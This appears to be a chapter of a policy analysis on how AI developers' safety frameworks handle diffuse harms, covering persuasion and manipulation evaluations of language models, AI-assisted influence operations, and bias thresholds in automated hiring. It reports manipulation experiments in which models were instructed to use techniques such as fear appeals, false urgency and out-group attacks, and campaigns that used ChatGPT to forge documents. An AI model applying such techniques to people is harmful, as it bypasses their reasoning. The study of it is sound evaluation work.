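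OpenAI also sets a High threshold for AI self-improvement, though reaching it would harm nobody directly. A model reaches this level when it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI includes the level as an early sign of faster progress, so that expensive preparations are complete before a model reaches the Critical level. A developer could use an early indicator for a diffuse harm in the same way, if it could find one that reliably came before the harm.

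### What counts as a single incident

On a plain reading, California's single-incident clause excludes deaths in unconnected conversations, so a chatbot could contribute to 500 deaths a year without meeting the law's minimum. Diffuse harms never reach the minimum under a clause like this only because the definition doesn't add them up, so their absence from the list is no evidence that they are small.

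OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the phrase more loosely. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those from a single incident, so it could also cover manipulation. The older Preparedness Framework defines severe harm without the phrase, but its requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable has much the same effect.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A thousand thefts that criminals commit with the same model over a year could be one incident or a thousand. If they count as one because they share a cause, then a faulty update that reaches 100 million chatbot users in one day and contributes to 60 deaths before the developer withdraws it might also be one incident. If the thefts count separately, much of the harm behind the High cyber threshold falls outside the definition too. Either way, the phrase doesn't separate cyberattacks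 from chatbot harms as neatly as the current division requires.

There are sensible reasons to count harm by event. Governments already do so in emergency planning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. A thousand casualties in one day can overwhelm hospitals that would cope with the same number over a year. An event also has a date, so a company can report it and someone can investigate. These reasons matter a great deal for emergency services but less for a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because deaths that happen separately are as serious as the same number in one event.

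### The case for a short list

The best defence of the developers' choice is that stopping work is very expensive, so a company will keep a promise to stop only if it rarely has to do so. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had halted any of its AI development over safety. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research, and it had only three tracked categories at the time.

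A longer list of thresholds would also produce more false alarms. Suppose each threshold has a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping a new model, and the errors are independent. With three thresholds, about 27 percent of models would trigger at least one false alarm. With twelve, about 72 percent would. Few companies would tolerate that for long, and after repeated false alarms, staff might well ignore the next one, even if it concerned a biological weapon.

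This argument is a sound reason to have only a few well-defined thresholds, but it gives little guidance on which harms they should cover. One precise threshold for a diffuse harm might cause fewer false alarms than a vague one for a catastrophe. Developers can also attach a milder response than a halt, as Google does with its lower tier of capability levels. And having few thresholds doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promise. Anthropic's policy had only a few when the company dropped its general commitment to pause.

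Developers can add that leaving a harm off the list doesn't mean neglecting it. The Forum describes safety frameworks as a layer of scrutiny for risks that conventional methods may not handle, added to the broader risk management that many developers already have. Meta requires a review of every new launch to show that its risks are sufficiently mitigated. In principle, that review could hold back a product over bias or emotional harm as firmly as a threshold could.

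These arrangements mainly lack a public trigger like the cut-offs for Astra's biology tests. The companies have seldom said how much bias or dependence would make them delay a release. A company may have a strict internal standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to it.

The division may also be less firm inside the companies than in their written frameworks. In December 2025, OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness, whose job would include explaining how the company prepares for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman introduced the role by mentioning two challenges, the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find serious security flaws. Only the second fell under one of the tracked categories in OpenAI's framework.

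## Persuasion and misinformation

Developers have written capability thresholds for persuasion, which makes it the hardest case for premise 3, the claim that diffuse harms don't come with a trigger, a valid test and a matching safeguard. OpenAI had a persuasion threshold from December 2023 to April 2025. Google added one in September 2025 and still has it.

Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe or do, including by honest argument. Misinformation is false or misleading content, which can do harm even without a skilled persuader. The thresholds so far are all for persuasion or manipulation, and they cover misinformation only as one of the means a model might use.

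### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and defined the persuasion levels mostly by comparison with people. A Medium model wrote content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an average news article. A High model would be nearly as good as world-class humans at changing people's beliefs. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a High persuasion score at that stage would have blocked its release.

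In 2024, OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons, so OpenAI rated its persuasion risk as marginally Medium.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips of people, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with people. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the voice's persuasion risk Low.

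OpenAI tested later models using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human raters scored replies by the models and by real users, and OpenAI calculated how often a random model reply would score higher than a random human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI described anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. It rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, and no model reached High.

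For 16 months, OpenAI had a written threshold and a set of tests for a largely diffuse harm, and its staff applied them. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that nobody can write such a threshold.

OpenAI's persuasion levels left out the first step in building a threshold, which is to start from a harm and work backwards. OpenAI based its biological threshold on what a novice would need to carry out an attack, but its persuasion scale ranked models' skill against people's. World-class persuaders already work in politics and advertising, and few of them cause anything like the severe harm in OpenAI's definition. A model that matches them becomes dangerous when someone runs a million copies of it in front of a large audience, and the scale didn't measure the audience. It is hard to tell how a model whose replies beat 85 percent of Reddit comments would affect an election.

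### The removal and the reactions to it

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, explaining that it didn't fit the company's new criteria and that much of the remedy lay with society. No model was rated above Medium at the time, so the change lifted no restrictions on existing models, but it removed a limit that later models might have reached.

Fortune's report on the change quoted several critics. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, thought OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI and for those living under authoritarian governments.

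But an AI safety researcher who asked not to be named told Fortune that OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. The researcher thought the risk was difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risks from weapons or cyberattacks. This reasoning is much closer to premise 3 than anything in OpenAI's explanation is.

These views are compatible, since Etzioni was talking about how large the risk was becoming and the researcher about how well anyone could measure it. They do differ on whether a poor test is better than none, which depends on what the test triggers. Anthropic accepted poor tests for biology because classifiers were a manageable safeguard. OpenAI's old rule tied a ban on release to its persuasion score, a severe consequence to base on ratings of Reddit replies. OpenAI could have kept the levels and attached a milder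 response, such as closer monitoring of political use. It dropped the levels instead, and the public lost a score that the company had been publishing with its major models.

### Google's manipulation level

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change" people's beliefs and behavior in conversations about matters Google has identified as high-stakes, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google kept the level in version 3.1, from April 2026, and still calls it exploratory.

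Google's definition includes the harm, which OpenAI's scale lacked. It doesn't quantify "substantially", just as Anthropic's biological threshold doesn't quantify "significantly". A tester has to decide how large a change in belief counts as substantial and whether it would lead to severe harm.

Google recommends the same security for a model at this level as for one that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to recommend much stricter security. That reasoning is fair for stolen weights, because someone who stole a manipulative model would need weeks or months to do much with it. Social media companies could remove the accounts used in the campaign in the meantime, though this assumes that somebody would notice it.

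Google also has no lower tier for manipulation. Its Tracked Capability Levels cover only weapons and misalignment so far, though the company says it may add others. Manipulation looks like a natural candidate, because a slow harm could be significant for years before it became severe.

### The Gemini 3 Pro result

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the first published test against the level. The company recruited 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and checked whether people would sign a petition or give money.

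Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but the study found no significant difference between it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between two models, so this result is stronger evidence against a large increase in persuasiveness than against a smaller one. The results were well below the alert threshold, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level.

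For manipulation, the company bases the alert threshold mainly on efficacy, meaning how much the model changes what people believe or do compared with the cards. The report's text doesn't state how large an effect would trigger the alert. The framework also allows alert thresholds to draw on expert assessments and other information, so the decision need not rest on a single score.

Google DeepMind also measured propensity by counting how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, both when it was instructed to persuade and when it was just helping someone reach a decision. The increase did not affect whether the model reached the critical level, which covers what a model can achieve when somebody misuses it. The company said it would keep monitoring the increase and look into further safeguards.

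Google DeepMind has since expanded its assessment of manipulation, but its safeguards against it have developed much more slowly. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with roughly three for Gemini 3 Pro. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but none for manipulation.

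### Nine experiments in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the Gemini 3 Pro result and applies it on a much larger scale. The paper reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with a total of 10,101 people, one for each domain (public policy, finance and health) in each country (the UK, the US and India).

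The researchers treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger or inventing a deadline. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine.

Each participant first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was support for a proposal such as a reform of farm subsidies. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then split them into three groups of roughly equal size:

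- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.
- Another talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- The control group had no AI and turned over cards that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five turns from each side. Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and made two choices that appeared to have real consequences. In policy experiments, they could sign a petition and then donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented. In finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In health experiments, they could ask for advice and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement.

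The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the model to the odds with the cards. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. Among people who initially opposed the position they were about to hear on a policy, 174 of the 553 who read cards changed sides (31 percent), compared with 232 of 508 (46 percent) with the model that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. The odds of changing sides were 174 to 379 with the cards and 232 to 276 with the model, a ratio of 1.83.

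| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In each cell, the first figure is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a goal. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the model given only a goal did significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Effects on behaviour were mostly smaller than effects on belief, and several, including all those in health, were too small to distinguish from chance.

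### Which number would be the threshold?

If Google set its alert at an odds ratio of 3, Gemini 3 Pro would exceed it only on the two measures of belief in finance, among all the results in the table. A developer could use the worst result in any domain as its trigger, but it would then be basing its response to a model's political influence on an exercise with two imaginary funds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testing in one domain is not enough to assess the others. They suggest testing wherever people will use a model for high-stakes decisions, which for a general-purpose chatbot would mean testing in many domains.

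A less obvious problem is that the odds ratios depend on how persuasive the control condition was. Talking to the manipulative model strengthened the views of 49 percent of the relevant participants in finance and 59 percent in health, so by this measure the model did better in health. But the cards alone strengthened the views of 58 percent in health and only 17 percent in finance, so the odds ratio is about 1 in health and 4.76 in finance. The finance cards may have been less convincing because they looked like analysts' notes, while the health cards looked like focus group reviews. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the odds ratio in finance would have been about 0.7, even with the same 49 percent.

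Uplift in biology also depends on a baseline, which OpenAI sets as the tools available in 2021. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for persuasion, where the alternative could be a leaflet, a television advertisement or a canvasser at the door. Both the cards and the model were one-sided in these experiments, so the odds ratios measure how much a conversation adds to a one-sided text, not how much either one persuades people who would otherwise have read nothing.

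Developers could fix this problem by using the same comparison every time, either a standard set of cards or trained human persuaders. The ratio would still be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could meaningfully compare it from one model to the next, which is mainly what an alert threshold requires.

Differences between countries are harder to deal with. Results differed between at least two countries on all four outcomes in all three domains, and India differed from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, by signing or paying, even though fewer of them came to hold their views more strongly. A threshold on belief could therefore miss effects on behaviour, and vice versa. These comparisons pool all the groups, including the people who read cards, so they show that people in the three countries respond differently to the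 whole exercise, but not that AI adds more in one country than in another. Google's 2025 test, run only in the UK, was still a weak basis for judging a product that it sells worldwide.

### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model given only a goal.

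The first model used manipulative cues more than three times as often but was hardly more successful. On policy, about 49 percent of people who were initially opposed changed sides after talking to it, compared with 46 percent for the other model, which was not a significant difference. The instruction did affect some outcomes in finance and health. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources of information were associated with larger changes in belief. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

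A threshold on the frequency of cues would therefore be a poor guide to how many people a model persuades. It could still be worth having, since Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even when it fails, but the developer would have to justify the threshold by the harm of the attempt itself.

The frequency also depends on whether the participants are real or simulated. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated people, the rates rose to 64.5 percent for the model with instructions and 22.3 percent for the model with only a goal. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the model with only a goal would pass the test on real people and fail it on simulated ones.

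An AI model did the counting, and on clear examples it agreed with experts about 95 percent of the time. On difficult cases that an earlier version had flagged, its agreement with human raters fell to 57 percent. The experts and the human raters didn't agree with each other on such cases either, which suggests that the concept itself lacks clear boundaries.

### What makes a model persuasive

In the largest study so far, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual both mattered less than many people had feared. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a better prompt up to 27 percent. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts and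 claims. Akbulut and colleagues point out that evidence on tailoring is mixed, since a 2024 study found that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

These results make it harder to decide when to test. A capability threshold assumes that the important jump comes with a new, more powerful model, which the developer tests before release. If additional training matters more than size, somebody could train an older model with public weights to be more persuasive than a newer one that has just passed its test. To allow for this, a developer could retrain the model as an attacker might and then test it, as OpenAI's framework already suggests for other risks.

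A safeguard that made a model less persuasive in general would also make it worse at explaining things, because answers full of relevant facts are persuasive. Those are also the answers people want when they ask about a mortgage or a vaccine. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success counts both honest and manipulative persuasion. Their model may have done so well in finance partly because a conversation helped people understand the funds.

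Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 460,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer that wants to limit the harm without limiting useful argument could test how often a model makes false claims when told to persuade. This rate is easier to measure than a change in society's beliefs, and training can reduce it.

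Refusals can also reduce part of the danger. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, examines whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. It reports that in August 2025, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and tried less often on unambiguously harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models improved while Gemini got worse, so developers evidently have some control over this. Few people have a good reason to ask for help recruiting terrorists, so strict refusals there block few legitimate requests. But campaigners, charities and students all have legitimate reasons to ask for help with ordinary political persuasion.

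### From a conversation to a campaign

Even a perfect laboratory measurement of persuasion would not show that a model could cause severe harm. These studies pay participants to concentrate, but in everyday life a person can close the window, hear the other side from a friend or forget the conversation within days, as most participants in OpenAI's voice study apparently did. Researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm in an experiment to test for it. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small changes as a sign of larger ones, reasoning that slight harm to individuals could add up to serious harm to a society.

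A capability threshold based on tests of a model's persuasiveness leaves out the size of its audience, which can vary far more. Suppose a hypothetical campaign targets 10 million voters who oppose its position, and 1 percent of them have a proper conversation with its chatbot. If the chatbot changes 14 more minds per 100 people than a leaflet would, as in the policy experiments, the campaign gains 14,000 more supporters than it would with leaflets. A model twice as persuasive would raise that gain to 28,000. Getting 10 percent of the voters to talk to the original model would raise it to 140,000.

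Real influence operations seem to spend much of their effort on reaching an audience. In October 2026, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI had banned the accounts behind two campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

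The campaigns that worked in these cases borrowed credibility through a research centre, an official-looking document or a byline in an existing outlet. The comments, which came closest to direct persuasion at scale, did worst. In OpenAI's biological threat model, an AI model that supplies laboratory skill removes the main obstacle. The obstacle for an influence campaign seems to be getting people to notice and trust it, and a more persuasive AI model removes only part of that.

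Two campaigns are not much evidence, and OpenAI's report could include only operations that it detected. The campaigns also involve abilities that Google's published tests leave out. Akbulut and colleagues studied a model that talks directly to the person it is trying to influence, and didn't assess its use as a tool for producing propaganda. A model that can forge a convincing ministry memo, or keep seven fake journalists consistent for months, might be dangerous even if it is mediocre at persuading people in conversation. Developers could test for both abilities before release, which would give them a threat model much closer to the weapons case, with an identifiable attacker and a series of steps.

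The two campaigns support OpenAI's preference for monitoring the rest of the problem after release, because no test of ChatGPT before release could have revealed the campaigns.

### Triggers based on reach

The European Union's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold based on number of users rather than capability. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated as "very large". It must then assess each year how its service might contribute to harms such as damage to elections and public debate, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit.

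This has the form of an if-then rule, but the trigger is audience size, and the rule requires an assessment without requiring the company to stop. It also avoids most of the difficulties with the experiments, because a company can count its users without choosing a set of cards, and the count covers all subjects at once. Audience size is also the factor that varies most, as it was for the two products in the earlier illustration.

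A threshold based on user numbers can miss influence campaigns, because the people they reach may never have used the chatbot that helped write the material. The Iranian operators needed a few ChatGPT accounts and some willing editors. Such campaigns depend on the audiences of the news outlets and social networks that carry their material, and the Act already applies to the largest networks. Counting chatbot users makes more sense when the worry is that a chatbot influences the people who talk to it, whether because its developer intends it to or because its training gave it an unnoticed slant.

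The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers who sign should always assess. This risk covers strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The size of the audience is therefore part of the risk, but the model's developer is responsible for assessing it.

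Like Google and OpenAI, xAI now covers manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside weapons and cyberattack.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator can apply that definition after the event, if it can establish the cause, but a developer has to assess its model before release. At that stage it can ethically produce only minor outcomes, such as a study participant signing a petition for an invented charity or losing part of a $3 bonus.

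## Bias and discrimination

Developers who test persuasion have no agreed baseline to compare a chatbot with. US regulators chose one for hiring in 1978. They divide the selection rate for each group of applicants by the rate for the group selected most often, and treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. Discrimination in hiring has some features of a diffuse harm, yet it has a numerical cut-off, which poses a problem for premise 3. Whether the cut-off would help an AI developer depends on what the ratio measures and who can measure it.

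### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If a test selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the second group's rate is 70 percent of the first's, which is below the 80 percent threshold.

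The employer may still be able to use the test, but normally has to validate it first, for example by showing that scores predict job performance or that the test's content represents the work. The employer should also look for equally valid procedures with less adverse impact. If it can't justify the test, the test counts as discriminatory under the guidelines. Google's alert thresholds work in a similar way.

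The ratio means little when few people apply. If a procedure gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.80 through luck alone about 56 percent of the time with 10 applicants in each of two groups, about 12 percent of the time with 100 in each, and almost never with 1,000. The guidelines allow agencies to disregard a low ratio that comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and to look at results over a longer period. Agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.80 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If a company selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but a gap of 500 people is very unlikely to be due to luck.

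The hiring tool described earlier lowers one group's callback rate from 10 to 8 percent. If everyone else's rate stays at 10 percent, the ratio is exactly 0.80, so the tool would fall just outside the rule. This is a minor defect, because a slightly misplaced threshold makes little difference when the harm is gradual.

### The rule's legal standing in 2026

The guidelines rest on the principle of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court recognised the principle in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, discussed how the principle might apply to AI selection tools.

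The current administration is trying to end this approach. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281 directs the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, which makes it hard for the agency to act on technology that discriminates unintentionally. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, calls the guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledges that they were still in effect. The EEOC then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that no final rule had yet appeared. Other agencies could continue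 to apply the guidelines.

In *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), Constangy expects liability for disparate impact to outlast the guidelines, because withdrawing them would not repeal the statute. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking their selection rates.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection would apply to almost any cut-off for bias. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to equalise them. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. Former leaders of the federal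 equal-employment agencies disagree with the Office's opinion. In a response summarised by Husch Blackwell, they point out that it relies on a concurrence that no other justice joined, and that the Court has long considered the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact compatible. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law on simpler grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

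This dispute is about what an employer should have to do about unequal results, and it would continue even if everyone agreed on every ratio. It does show that a crude correction for bias may wrong the people it moves down the list. Weapons thresholds mostly avoid this difficulty, because refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen wrongs almost nobody.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies the same ratio to automated hiring tools. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit gives an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio below which an employer must act, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular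 law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. The law covers a tool whose score outweighs every other factor in the decision. A company that gives a model's score 51 percent of the weight and an interview 49 percent therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same model with the weights reversed may not.

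Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the city had found one possible breach across 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies.

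The published audits are not very informative either. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024, and 53 percent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the finding that 96 percent of the ratios in the 13 distinct reports behind *Null Compliance* were above 0.80. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.80, about 71 percent of such reports would include at least one that did. Anyone who uses the ratio as a pass mark has to specify whether one low ratio is enough to fail.

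Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.90, and another 20 applicants didn't state their race. If all 20 belonged to the second group, selecting them all would make the ratio 1.08, and rejecting them all would make it 0.75. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.80. If the missing applicants are assumed to resemble the others, the figure is 28 percent.

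Some audits contain almost no information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and use test data when real data is too scarce. In one audit, the test data consisted of randomly generated scores.

Even with complete data, an audit can give the wrong answer if it doesn't match how the employer uses the tool. For tools that score applicants, audits under the law compare the share of each group above the median score. A technical critique, *Local Law 144* (2023), argues that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, if two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, and the second group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower, about 54 percent of the first group and 46 percent of the second score above the overall median, for a ratio of 0.85.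 If the employer interviews only people above a score that 10 percent of the first group reach, about 7 percent of the second group reach it, and the ratio drops to 0.69 with the same model and applicants.

A city could fix much of this by defining the covered tools more tightly, requiring each employer to use its own data and setting a pass mark. The ratio would still not be a fixed property of the model, because it also depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cutoff.

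### Why one fairness number can't settle the matter

Equal selection rates are only one idea of fairness. Someone might care more about whether a tool's predictions are equally reliable for each group, or whether it makes mistakes about each group equally often. These aims conflict, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why using tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The argument depends on an identity that holds for any group and any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

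FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk.

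Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
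| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get the label in the first group as in the second. The developer could match the false-positive rates by raising the second group's rate to 0.20. The tool would then wrongly label 160 people in that group as high-risk, and the label would be right only half the time for that group.

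The news organisation ProPublica presented a gap in error rates as evidence that one such tool was racially biased. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) showed that a tool without predictive bias will produce such a gap when used on groups with different base rates. The tool can still do harm, because the people it wrongly labels may get harsher penalties. The base rates may also be distorted, because arrest records are an imperfect guide to who commits crimes.

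Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a risk score. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a tool can't meet three conditions at once: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too.

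The same arithmetic applies to hiring. If the tool predicts who would do a job well, it selects 500 people from the first group in the table and 200 from the second. The impact ratio is 0.40, far below the four-fifths line, even though the tool is equally reliable for both groups. This is a good reason for the guidelines to call for validation when the ratio is low, rather than treat the ratio as proof of discrimination.

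A developer therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness to limit, and people with different values will choose differently. Biological tests don't conflict like this, because doing better on one never forces a model to do worse on another. A cut-off for bias can still be precise, because once someone has chosen the measure, an auditor can calculate it more exactly than anyone can currently calculate how much a model helps a novice make a virus.

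### What a developer could test before release

The developer of a general-purpose model is further from the hiring decision than a company that sells recruitment software. It doesn't know which positions employers will use the model to fill, who will apply or how much weight managers will give the model's answers. It can still run the matched test described earlier, for example by changing only the applicant's name.

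This test is quick to run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in callbacks from 10 to 8 percent, a developer would need about 3,200 applications in each group, or fewer with well-designed pairs. A model could process them all in a few hours, whereas the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks.

However, a matched test detects only unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants. Suppose a model ignores names and accepts everyone except applicants with a career gap of more than a year, and 10 percent of men and 30 percent of women who apply have such a gap. Changing the name makes no difference, so the model passes the matched test. But it accepts 90 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.78. Whether this disparity is justified depends on whether career gaps predict job performance, which the developer can't establish for every job in advance.

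A developer could therefore set a release limit on unequal treatment by the model itself. A limit on unequal results makes sense only for a particular use, such as hiring, where the employer will usually hold the data.

### A quality limit instead of a capability threshold

Capability thresholds work only if a model below some level of ability can't do much harm, which isn't true of bias. *Null Compliance* notes that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the EEOC settled, in 2023, involved a system that automatically screened out all older applicants, which a single line of code can do. No particular ability separates safe hiring tools from discriminatory ones, so a low score on a test of general ability wouldn't show that a tool is safe.

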